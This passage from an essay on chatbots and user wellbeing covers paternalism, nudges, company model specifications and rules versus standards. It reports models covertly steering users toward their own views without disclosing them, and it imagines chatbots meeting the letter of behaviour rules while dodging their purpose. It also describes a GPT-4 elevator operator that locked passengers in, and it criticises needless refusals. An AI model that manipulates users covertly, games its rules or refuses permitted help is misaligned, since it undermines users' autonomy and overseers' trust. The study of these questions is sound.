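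Heathwood describes a case in which the person does end up satisfied. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them. Heathwood thinks this life would be better for you if it fulfilled more of your desires, though he wouldn't accept the offer himself and doesn't think refusing is irrational. A chatbot could do the same to the accountant by praising her spreadsheets for a year until she no longer wanted to paint. Even if she ended up happier, most people would object to how the chatbot changed her. So whichever theory of wellbeing a company adopts, it needs rules about how its chatbot may influence people.

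### Listing the components

Many researchers avoid choosing a theory and instead list things that most theories count as good. *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in The Gradient, defends this approach. It argues that people have lived well without agreeing on a definition of wellbeing, and that they widely agree that close relationships, engaging work, a sense of growth and positive emotions help. But the essay still relies on a theory, because it goes on to treat the "psychological experience of humans" as what ultimately matters, an assumption that the experience machine calls into question.

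The best-known list comes from the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. As Laukkonen and colleagues summarize it, his domains are health of body and mind, satisfaction with life, a sense of purpose, good character and close ties to other people. Denton and colleagues list four facets of wellbeing that chatbots in particular may affect, and for each one they set an immediate benefit against a long-term risk:

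| Facet | What the user may gain now | What the user may lose over time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognition | Less mental effort and faster work | Critical thinking, memory and expertise |
| Relationships | Company, and practice for difficult conversations | Social skills and patience with other people |
| Feeling | Comfort at any hour | Emotional resilience |
| Identity and agency | Confidence, and a private place to explore who they are | Trust in their own judgment, and the sense that their work is their own |

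This list shows a designer what to watch for. If the accountant lets the chatbot choose her subjects and colors, she may stop feeling that the paintings are hers, though Denton and colleagues cite evidence that people keep a sense of ownership when they control the core ideas. But the list leaves out physical health, which is half of the "health and wellbeing" goal, and money, which is most of the accountant's problem. VanderWeele's list covers health, and some versions add financial security.

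A list also doesn't show how much each item matters. Suppose a company scored the accountant's prospects out of 100. Her present job gets 64 for meaning and 64 for finances, while painting gets 90 for meaning and 40 for finances. Painting scores higher on an ordinary average, by 65 to 64. Her present job scores higher on a geometric mean, by 64 to 60, because multiplying the two scores and taking the square root penalizes a low score more heavily. An engineer who chose between these formulas would be deciding how much risk a good life should contain, and probably wouldn't notice.

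### Disagreement between cultures and faiths

People from different traditions would disagree about the scores themselves. Laukkonen and colleagues contrast Aristotle's life of virtuous activity with Confucian traditions, which emphasize harmony and obligations to others, and Buddhist traditions, which see flourishing as liberation from craving. A Confucian adviser might begin with the parents the accountant supports. A Buddhist might ask whether she wants to paint or to be called a painter. A chatbot that used only VanderWeele's domains might overlook both concerns.

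*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this kind of disagreement. The researchers put 807 questions to 20 AI models and had other AI models grade the answers on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. One set of graders used a general standard meant to suit people of many beliefs, and the other used a Christian one. The average score was 78 on the general standard and 61 on the Christian one. The difference was much larger for faith (79 and 48) than for health (80 and 75).

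One of their sample questions comes from someone with a successful career who feels empty. A typical model suggests journaling, therapy and reflecting on "what genuinely matters to you". The researchers prefer an answer that quotes Augustine, describes purpose as a calling from God, and recommends prayer and a pastor. They call the models' usual outlook "Procedural Secularism", meaning that the models avoid religious commitments and prioritize autonomy and how people feel.

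Much of the fall in scores comes from how the answers were graded. Graders who look for Christian reasoning will mark down answers that leave it out, and the researchers say that the lower scores don't mean the models failed. The models can produce Christian answers when a user asks for them. But Skytland and colleagues are right that the usual answer isn't neutral, because it presents purpose as something people work out for themselves, while many Christians believe that God gives it to them. Still, quoting Scripture to users who haven't mentioned religion would be more presumptuous than suggesting that they keep a journal.

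The small drop for health is encouraging for a company that wants to start supporting users' wellbeing. Christians and secular doctors mostly agree about sleep, exercise and medication, even if they disagree about why the body matters.

### What law has that wellbeing lacks

People disagree about law too, but legislatures and courts have the authority to settle those disagreements. New York's legislature set the age limit in its chatbot law at 18 despite a trade group's objection, and companies have to comply whether or not that limit was wise. Where the wording is vague, as in the ban on flattery, a court can eventually decide what it means.

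Nobody has final authority over what makes a life go well. A company can publish a list of what counts as wellbeing, but a Buddhist user has no reason to treat it as definitive. The Gradient essay, much like Laukkonen and colleagues, suggests that different communities could write different constitutions for their AI systems. The accountant has the best claim to decide what makes her own life go well, though her claim is weaker if the chatbot has spent a year changing what she wants.

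A company can therefore have its chatbot ask about each component of wellbeing on a list and let the user decide how much each one matters. It can rule out flattery and manipulation for all users, since they are bad on almost every account of wellbeing, at least most of the time. With the accountant, the chatbot would be frank about her eleven sales and ask who else depends on her salary. If she replied that God had called her to paint, it would help her think about her decision in those terms.

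## Supporting people without overruling them

The accountant now knows what painters usually earn and that her friends bought most of her eleven paintings, and she still wants to resign. A chatbot built to support her wellbeing might have good reason to think she is making a mistake. It could help her anyway, argue with her, or decline to draft the resignation letter. A company choosing between these responses has to consider how likely the chatbot is to be right and whose decision it is.

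### What counts as paternalism

In Mill's view, the decision is hers and others may only try to persuade her, but he wanted them to try. In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, "Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual," he rejects "selfish indifference" and calls for much more effort to promote the good of others.

Paternalism is interference without consent for the person's own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), the philosopher Gerald Dworkin adds that the person's good must be the only reason for the interference. He also counts lying and withholding information that someone has a right to have as interference, so a chatbot can be paternalistic even though it can't force anyone to do anything. Falsely telling the accountant that the art market had collapsed, purely to keep her in a secure job, would be paternalism. Flattering her to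 keep her subscribed would be exploitation rather than paternalism, because it wouldn't be for her good.

Philosophers also distinguish soft paternalism from hard paternalism, often using Mill's example of a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would hold him back if there were no way to warn him, because he might not know about the damage, but would let him cross once he knew. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then.

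Joel Feinberg, who wrote the most thorough defense of soft paternalism, asked whether a choice is "voluntary enough". Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that a choice is less voluntary if, for example, it rests on a factual mistake or the person is too upset to think clearly. The larger and more permanent the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be. The accountant can probably return to accounting, so a chatbot needs only modest evidence that she has thought about resigning. Someone who talks about suicide in a moment of despair may be about to do something irreversible, so a soft paternalist can support the crisis protocols that state laws require.

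Arneson thinks Feinberg went too far in ruling out hard paternalism. Making drivers wear seat belts barely limits their control over their lives, whereas a religious government that dictated every important choice would take away nearly all of it. Arneson argues that it would be fanatical to forbid a tiny interference when the good at stake is enormous. This is a good argument for seat belt laws because governments have decades of data on car crashes, but a chatbot that has read forty messages about someone's career rarely has evidence of that quality.

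It also matters whether the chatbot questions the accountant's means or her ends. If she wants to earn a living from painting but plans to sell only to friends, the chatbot can point out that her plan won't achieve her own goal. If it objects that security matters more than art, it is replacing her goal with another. Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which allows interference only when people are mistaken about means, from strong paternalism, which also allows it when their ends are mistaken.

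### The case for nudges

*Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) defends influencing people for their own good without force or lies. Its example is a cafeteria director who discovers that the order of the food affects what customers take. She could arrange it to make them healthier, arrange it at random, or try to make them as fat as possible. She has to choose some order, and hardly anyone would defend the last two options.

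Thaler and Sunstein later called this kind of influence a nudge, which changes people's behavior predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. Defaults can be powerful nudges. Thaler and Sunstein cite a study of a retirement savings plan in which initial enrollment rose from 49% to 86% when the employer enrolled new workers automatically and let them opt out.

Many nudges, such as warning labels on cigarette packets, aren't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition because they don't interfere with anyone's liberty, but they can still be objectionable. Some nudges work without people noticing. In one experiment, office workers paid for their coffee more often when a picture of eyes hung above the pot, though most of them either hadn't seen it or hadn't connected it with paying. Others exploit poor reasoning, as automatic enrollment exploits inertia. Gingerich (2015)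 quotes the philosophers Hausman and Welch, who say nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing". Critics discussed in Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* add that people can't easily control a power they can't see.

A company can answer part of this by being open about its nudges. In a study of end-of-life care, a default influenced people just as much after researchers told them that someone had chosen it because defaults usually work. If that holds more widely, a company has little excuse for hiding them.

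The objections apply more strongly to chatbots than to cafeterias. A cafeteria shows every customer the same row of food, but a chatbot can fit its wording to one person in private and try again if she resists. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (Parmer, 2023) describes the worry that designers can rely on people to guide themselves toward the designers' ends. Suppose the chatbot asks the accountant ten questions about her mortgage and none about her paintings. She could reason her way to staying in her job and feel she had decided entirely for herself.

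### Facts, questions, breaks and refusals

A chatbot that tells a user a relevant fact usually gives her more control over her decision. If the accountant would lose her health insurance by resigning, she'll want to know. But a chatbot can also mislead her by selecting facts that favor one side, and exaggeration is a kind of lying. Arneson considers exaggerating the dangers of smoking to a woman named Sally so that she won't smoke. Even if smoking is bad for her, the lie overrides the weight she would give the risks herself.

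The most natural way for a chatbot to check whether a choice is informed is to ask a question. Asking the accountant "How long would your savings last?" leaves the decision with her. The question becomes interference if the chatbot won't help with her letter until she gives a satisfactory answer.

Unlike a lockout, a suggestion to take a break is a nudge that the lonely man can ignore. But if the chatbot repeats it every few minutes, he may reasonably feel harassed.

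Withholding help is harder to classify. The accountant is still free to resign if a friend won't write her resignation letter, because she can write it herself. A chatbot's refusal matters more if she can't easily get the help elsewhere. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a sample specification under which a model should explain risks a person may have missed and then respect the person's choice. According to the specification, a model that substitutes its own judgment on personal matters "usurps a choice" that belongs to someone else.

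An AI that openly disagrees with the accountant can still respect her choice, because it gives her reasons she can reject. Chatbots often disagree less openly. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 questions without a correct answer, such as whether an employee should report a colleague's mistake. They made each model pick a side, then asked it in fresh conversations to help someone who leaned toward that side and someone who leaned the other way. Two other AI models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favored the side the tested model had picked.

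If *s*₁ is the score when the user agrees with the model and *s*₂ is the score when the user disagrees, the researchers calculate two quantities:

- The model's own influence is *m* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2.
- The influence of the user's position is *d* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / 2.

A chatbot that strongly backs every user scores +4 and −4, so its *m* is 0 and its *d* is 4. One that scores +3 and +1 pushes both users toward its own side, and its *m* is 2 and its *d* is 1.

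When the researchers asked for a one-sided argument, all six models could argue either side, with an average *d* of 3.87. They differed much more when a user described a question hypothetically and wanted help thinking it through. On public policy, three models mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 tended to push its own view, and two gave no verdict in about 88% of their replies.

Across all topics, the models one-sidedly criticized the user's position in 46% of these hypothetical cases when they disagreed with it, compared with 16% when they agreed. In 85% of the replies that criticized the user's position, the model didn't disclose that it had a view. Models were more open when the user faced the decision personally, but still stated a view as their own in fewer than one in five replies.

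A forced choice can overstate how much of an opinion a model has. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 took a strong position on only 4% of the policy questions. Human advisers also criticize plans without saying they disagree. But if the accountant hears only about risks, she needs to know whether she is getting a balanced summary or an argument against resigning.

### Which vape to buy

Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that chatbots should owe their users duties like those of a doctor or lawyer, and considers what this would mean for someone who asks for the best vape. A chatbot devoted to the user's interests might refuse to answer because vaping is bad for him. If he is an adult and vapes are legal where he lives, the chatbot could respond in at least four ways.

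| Response | What it respects | What it overrides or neglects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compares devices by price, battery life and nicotine strength | His decision to vape | It overrides nothing, but he may not know the risks |
| Mentions that nicotine is addictive, asks whether he smokes now, and compares the devices | His decision, and his interest in making it with the facts | His possible wish for an answer without a warning |
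| Recommends only the weakest devices without saying why | His freedom to buy something else | His chance to weigh nicotine strength for himself |
| Refuses and tells him not to vape | The chatbot's view of his health | His decision |

Mentioning the risk and then comparing the devices is the best of these. The question about smoking is useful because vaping is generally less harmful than cigarettes, so a smoker who wants to switch needs different advice from someone new to nicotine. If he ignores the question, he should still get the comparison.

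Erickson would also let the chatbot provide the information, and would keep refusals for egregious requests, such as help with something illegal or highly unethical. To identify those requests, Erickson suggests asking whether the harm is sudden or slow, how severe and likely it is, and whether it falls on other people. The harm from vaping is mostly slow and falls mostly on the user. If the user wanted to mix concentrated nicotine liquid at home, a mistake could poison him the same day, so the chatbot should check much more carefully that he knew what he was doing.

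In twenty years, the user may regret vaping. Arneson describes young adults who take up smoking for the image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret it. On Feinberg's view, their informed choice still stands, because the present self has authority over the future one. By the same reasoning, the chatbot could mention that many people regret starting, but it couldn't refuse on those grounds. Addiction makes the case harder. If the user has told the chatbot that he is trying to give up nicotine, then before recommending anything, it should ask whether he still wants to quit.

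### When users hand over their judgment

A chatbot can respect every choice a user makes and still weaken her ability to choose, if she asks it to do the choosing. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for three risks:

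- The conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality.
- The user was handing over moral judgments.
- The user was handing over personal decisions or actions that depend on their values.

The most common of the three severe risks, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The rates for the other two were between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. At least a moderate risk of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

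Some users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong, and accepted Claude's verdict that a partner was "toxic" or a "narcissist". One group asked for guidance before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Others sent romantic messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These ratings mostly measure the potential for harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that a user had acted against their own values. They found no confirmed cases of distorted moral judgment. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers saw each conversation separately and few people come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly. The AI rater also made mistakes, but its ratings were within one severity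 level of human ratings more than 95% of the time.

The researchers may also overstate the risk of frank advice. They list asking a chatbot to "tell me if I'm a good person" as an example of moderate risk, though they accept that deferring to someone can be perfectly healthy, as it often is with a doctor. The accountant loses nothing by asking once whether the chatbot would resign in her place and getting an honest answer, but if she asks what it would do about every decision for a year, she may stop trusting her own judgment, even if its advice is always good.

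This is a problem for anyone who wants chatbots to promote wellbeing, because the more good advice a chatbot offers, the more opportunities people have to defer to it. The chatbot could ask the accountant what she thinks before giving its own opinion, or ask what matters most to her in the decision. Sharma and colleagues think the user's immediate safety should come first in an emergency.

### Modes, roles and goals

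Anderson and colleagues propose an opt-in wellbeing mode. Users would consent to it in advance, and the ordinary chatbot would stay the same for people who just want a tool. They also warn that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it.

Within this mode, users would choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. If the accountant says she is going to resign, a concierge writes the letter, a collaborator works on her budget with her, and a coach asks how many paintings she has sold to strangers. With clear roles, she knows what kind of response to expect and can ask for criticism once instead of every time.

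But people's needs can change during a conversation. Someone may ask for help with a business idea and mention, hours later, that he hasn't slept for three days. Anderson and colleagues want the chatbot to watch for patterns like this, including growing distress and repeated requests for reassurance. It could then slow down, say what it has noticed, and ask whether he wants it to take a different role. Later, if he needed it, the chatbot would make stronger suggestions, such as getting outside help.

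Laukkonen and colleagues favor having users write their own goals, which the chatbot can then use to judge its advice. But people often struggle to say what they want. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by inferring people's motives from what they do on their computers. For example, a student may have a chatbot finish her homework because she has too many commitments, even though she wants to learn the subject.

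The researchers observed twelve people for at least four days each, and the participants judged that actions based on these inferences better met their underlying needs. The test was small, and a good rating for a proposed action doesn't show that it improves anyone's life. An inferred goal is also still a guess, and the student keeps control of the goal if the chatbot shows her that guess and lets her correct it.

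Anderson and colleagues also want the chatbot to give a brief reason, based on evidence or the user's stated goals, whenever it pushes back. The accountant can then judge the reason for herself. This would help with the hidden steering that Pradhan and colleagues found, if the stated reason is the real one.

Finally, users could override the chatbot, change their goals or switch roles at any time. This would protect them from a coach that is wrong or irritating, but it could make the coach useless when they most want help. Suppose the lonely man asks the chatbot to end their conversations at eleven, but five minutes past the limit he wants to continue. On Feinberg's view, an adult may bind his future self, so the company could offer a limit that takes a day to remove. Ending the session would then not be paternalistic, because he had consented to it.

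He may not need a limit that strict. Under Save More Tomorrow, which Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, workers agreed in advance to save more whenever they got a raise, but could leave the plan at any time. At the first company to use it, those who joined raised their savings from 3.5% of their pay to 11.6% in a little over two years, and very few dropped out. Resisting a chatbot late at night may be harder than staying in a savings plan, so a company should test both the strict limit and one that users can drop at any time.

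### Who would opt in

The people who most need a wellbeing mode may be the least likely to turn it on, because people who enjoy having a chatbot confirm their suspicions have little reason to ask for one that questions them. In a separate set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The researchers don't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply.

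Conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values got much lower ratings than average, which suggests that those users regretted what they did and might welcome a coach. But conversations in which users had come to believe something false got higher ratings than average. A man who thinks Claude has helped him uncover a conspiracy against him won't see any need for a wellbeing mode.

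Inertia will also keep people from turning on the wellbeing mode, even if they would like it. Fewer workers initially joined the retirement plan when they had to fill in a form, although most eventually joined plans of this kind when their employer matched their contributions. A company could turn the mode on for everyone and let people opt out, but then many users would get coaching they never asked for. If few people turned it off, that wouldn't prove they liked it, because inertia would also keep people from opting out.

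Thaler and Sunstein also discuss requiring people to choose. When employees must decide whether to join a retirement plan, more of them enroll than under an opt-in rule, but fewer than under automatic enrollment. A chatbot could ask new users what role they want it to play, and ask again if it notices a worrying pattern. People who just want a tool would have to answer one extra question.

Users shouldn't have to turn on a setting to stop a chatbot from coaxing them to stay online or telling them that their delusions are true. Soft paternalism can even justify challenging the man with the conspiracy theory when he hasn't asked for it, because his choices rest on a factual mistake. Coaching him about his career or social life should still require his permission. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that an opt-in mode can steer people through its labels and defaults, and they want auditors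 to check for this.

### The protest over GPT-4o

Users sometimes publicly reject a company's changes. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu of models. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and complained that its replacement was cold. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Earlier that year, OpenAI had withdrawn an update after users complained that ChatGPT was too flattering. Anderson and colleagues attribute both complaints to giving everyone the same default personality.

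Removing GPT-4o was paternalistic only if OpenAI did it for users' own good. Companies also retire models to save money or simplify a product. If a company did withdraw a warm model because it thought the model was bad for lonely people, it could cite the month-long British trial, in which warmth increased attachment without improving mental health. Users could reply that they knew they were talking to software, found it comforting, and had never asked the company to protect them from it.

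The protesters showed that they wanted a say in the decision. Their protest can't settle which side is right about users' wellbeing, because people who depend on a chatbot in a harmful way may defend it as passionately as people whose lives it has improved. A company in this position could make a less warm model the default, explain why, and give adults who prefer the warm one plenty of notice before withdrawing it. If the warm model were encouraging suicidal users to harm themselves, the company would have a strong reason to withdraw it immediately, however many other people loved it.

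## Writing the goal down

A company that has decided not to undermine its users' wellbeing, and to help those who ask for support, still has to write that decision down. The wording must guide a model through conversations nobody has foreseen and let an outsider tell whether the model followed it. Legislators face much the same problem, and legal scholars have studied it far longer than AI companies have.

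### Rules and standards

A rule fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard leaves someone to decide that case by case. For a chatbot, "show a reminder after two hours" is a rule, and "take reasonable care of people who talk for a long time" is a standard.

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal economist Louis Kaplow, compares the work that each requires. A rule takes more work to write, because lawmakers have to investigate the problem before any case comes up, while a standard takes more work to use, because people who want to obey it have to predict how a judge will apply it, and the judge then has to decide. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often similar situations recur. Suppose a good rule takes *F* more hours to write than a standard and saves *s* hours each time someone uses it. The rule takes less work overall once people have used it more than *F*/*s*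 times. For example, a rule that takes an extra 1,000 hours to write and saves half an hour per use saves time overall after 2,000 uses. For rare and varied situations, lawmakers do better with a standard, because writing a rule would mean working out answers for circumstances that may never arise.

This argument seems to favor rules for situations that come up often in a popular chatbot's conversations. People say good night to it constantly, so it makes sense for a company to think hard about that one reply. The case for a rule is weaker for the accountant who wants to paint, whose mixture of savings, talent and obligations may never come up again in quite the same form. A standard also takes less effort for a chatbot to apply than for a court, since a model can assess someone's circumstances in seconds. The main remaining drawback is unpredictability, because users and testers can't easily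 predict how the model will respond, and it may repeat a misjudgment in thousands of conversations.

Kaplow also warned against assuming that rules are simple. A rule about break reminders could make exceptions for people who are working, people under 18 and people who have turned the reminders off. Each exception makes the rule fit better but makes it harder to write and check.

Legislators use both rules and standards, often in one statute. California's SB 1119 has a rule limiting a child's session to one hour unless a parent changes the setting, and a standard on "excessive praise or flattery." The duty of reasonable care in negligence law is vaguer still. A clause on users' long-term wellbeing is therefore the same kind of thing as these laws, but it is even vaguer and lacks the institutions that make vague laws workable.

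When a court settles what reasonable care requires, it gives reasons, and later courts usually follow its decision. Kaplow noted that such a precedent can turn part of a standard into a rule. Judges also rely on canons of interpretation, conventions for reading legal texts. Under one canon, if two provisions passed together truly contradict each other, neither takes effect. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone's behavior, and agencies issue regulations that make broad statutes more precise. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies that train models on written principles have few comparable safeguards. The paper accepts vague wording because it lets a text adapt to new circumstances, but argues that it is riskier when nobody is responsible for settling what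 it means.

### What the developers have written

Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution on January 22, 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes it as a text that shapes the model during training and explains the company's reasons as well as its wishes. The constitution treats wellbeing as part of being helpful, so Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to the immediate request. It warns against fostering reliance that isn't in a person's interest and treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. If a user wants help with something legal that endangers only the user, Claude has to weigh the user's welfare against their autonomy and should generally lean toward autonomy.

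Anthropic mostly prefers standards to rules, partly because of what Claude might learn from rules. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raised an emotional topic, even when that didn't serve the person, Claude might learn more broadly to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. That worry is plausible, but the standard is still hard to apply. Nobody knows whether the lonely man would, on reflection, endorse his two hours a night, and he may never have reflected on it.

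OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to its Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and a fifth followed on October 29, 2026. The update of October 27, 2025 added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness, so OpenAI evidently had people like the lonely man in mind. The same version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), also aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible.

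The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style instructions, explaining in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. This is a version of Kaplow's case for standards.

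The new text is fairly direct about conflicts between what a user asks for and what might be good for him. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the passage, which says that a model that optimizes for immediate approval serves people badly, but one that privately decides what they "really" want is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help him think, but it shouldn't treat its guess about his eventual decision as a decision he has already made. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, summarizes the position as warning people when they are being foolish but letting them go ahead.

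So both companies would have the chatbot speak up and then leave the choice to the user. They differ more in how they organize their documents. Mowshowitz observes that the Model Spec consists of principles and rules for action, while Claude's constitution emphasizes character, and he thinks the October revision widened that gap. OpenAI also assigns each part of the Model Spec a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level instruction in a conversation. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle, and even hints from the context can override a guideline.

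These levels can matter more than the wording. OpenAI put "Respect real-world ties" at root level when it introduced the section. Suppose the man tells ChatGPT to stop mentioning other people and keep him company. His instruction would override a user-level principle about encouraging friendships. A root-level section would still prevent the chatbot from telling him he needs nobody else, though the chatbot could honor his wish not to hear about walking groups. That seems the right division, since he can decline advice without also allowing the chatbot to isolate him.

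Google has published less of this kind. In listing where developers set their systems' principles, Kolt and colleagues cite a constitution for Anthropic and a model specification for OpenAI, but safety filters for Google. The 2025 version of Google's guidelines for its Gemini app set the general aim of being helpful while avoiding harm, then mostly listed outputs to avoid, such as instructions for self-harm. Such a list covers dangerous requests but gives little direction when a user asks for another hour of harmless conversation.

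### Three texts for the lonely man

Suppose a legislature writes a rule for people like the lonely man: "After every two hours of continuous use, the operator shall display a notice suggesting a break." China's draft rules contained a similar duty, and OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* mentions that ChatGPT already shows break reminders during long sessions.

This text tells the company what to build and the man what to expect, and an inspector can check compliance with a clock. But the man talks for about two hours, so the notice will appear roughly when he is saying good night, and on a night when he stops after 115 minutes it won't appear at all. It will also interrupt someone who has spent two productive hours on a tax return. The rule doesn't affect what the chatbot says to the man about his sister. And a company that wanted to keep him online could easily do so while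 complying, by counting any five-minute pause as the end of a session or by printing the notice in pale gray under a new question about his childhood.

Suppose the company writes a general clause into its specification: "Care about the user's long-term wellbeing, and not only about what he wants tonight." This covers everything the reminder misses, including the sister, his sleep, and problems nobody at the company has thought of. It also gives the model rough guidance for unusual cases. A chatbot that flatters him all evening and never mentions his friends clearly fails to follow the clause, regardless of the time.

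The clause leaves open nearly every question on which reasonable people differ. One reader will think that care requires the chatbot to bring up the man's isolation, while another will think it requires respecting an adult's choice about how to spend his evenings. The clause is also the easiest of the three to satisfy in words alone. The chatbot can tell him every night that it cares about him and hopes he is looking after himself, and then ask another question. If anyone complained, the company could point to those sentences as evidence.

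A third text derives observable behaviors from the clause. For the lonely man, a first draft might look like this:

- When the user says he is leaving, the chatbot says goodbye. It doesn't ask a new question or hint at something he will miss.
- It doesn't claim to be lonely without him or hurt that he is going.
- When he complains about someone who isn't there, it doesn't pronounce on that person's character from his account alone.
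- If he has set himself a goal and asked for help with it, the chatbot brings it up at the time they agreed.
- If he has said over several weeks that he sees nobody, it asks once whether he would like help with that, and drops the subject if he declines.

Two people who read the same transcript will usually agree on whether the chatbot did these things. Companies already work at this level of detail. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of its models to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…", according to its release notes. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance, which also requires someone to decide what reliance looks like in a reply.

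But the list doesn't cover problems nobody thought of when writing it, or the evenings that even a well-behaved chatbot takes up. He might also get around the last item without meaning to, because a man who sees nobody may never say so. The chatbot would have to notice what he leaves out, which is much less reliable than noticing what he says.

A chatbot could also follow the letter of the list but not its purpose. If the first item bans hooks after he says good night, the chatbot could use them ten minutes earlier, when he is getting tired but hasn't yet said anything. It could ask about his isolation in a tone that invites him to decline. A product manager might plan this, but training that rewards long conversations and penalizes only the listed behaviors could produce the same result without anyone intending it.

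The behaviors therefore work best with the general clause above them, so that a reviewer can object to a hook at 10:50 even though no item forbids it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's October 2026 version similarly asks models to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and forbids them to get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. The break reminder can stay too, as a backstop that works even when the model's judgment fails.

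### Ambiguity in written principles

Even a sensible general clause has to be interpreted. In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, operated an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger had told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the elevator to keep them safe. Some time later, under the same laws, it let them out, reasoning that continued confinement might do more harm than good.

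The researchers measured how common such ambiguity is using 56 principles from Anthropic's earlier constitution, a list of short instructions quite unlike the 2026 document. They asked five open models to judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each principle. For 20 of the 56, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85%.

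These figures make the principles look somewhat worse than they are, because one dissenter out of five is enough to count as disagreement. Many of the conversations also probably had nothing to do with the principle. It is unclear, for example, whether a reply to someone asking for a soup recipe has to indicate anything about humanity. This is still a defect in the text, because nobody wrote down when the principle applies. A wellbeing clause would have the same defect if it didn't make clear whether it covers a nurse looking up a drug interaction.

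The five models also tended to interpret principles broadly when given no instructions for interpreting them. If other models do the same with a wellbeing clause, a company that only wanted its chatbot to avoid undermining users' wellbeing could end up with one that promotes it.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law. The first was to tell the judges how to interpret a principle, using 12 strategies based on legal canons and theories. For example, one strategy told judges to read the words narrowly, and another to read them broadly in light of their purpose. The researchers tested the strategies on the five principles that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Giving no guidance produced the most disagreement, or nearly the most, for all five.

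The benefit varied by principle. Many strategies helped with the principle to "minimize assumptions about the user not explicitly supported by the dialogue", which would matter if a chatbot started guessing about the lonely man's friends. Only a few helped with the principle about humanity's benefit. A company therefore can't pick one strategy and apply it to the whole document.

The second remedy was to rewrite the principles, as an agency does when it clarifies a vague statute. An AI model proposed new wordings, and another model judged conversations under each wording 12 times, once with each interpretive strategy. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the 12 readings finds that a reply complies, the entropy is

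*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

This is 0 when all the readings agree, about 0.41 when one differs from the rest, and 1 when they split six to six. The five principles in this test, shortened here, all differed from those in the first.

| Original principle | Best revision | Average entropy before | Average entropy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
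| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

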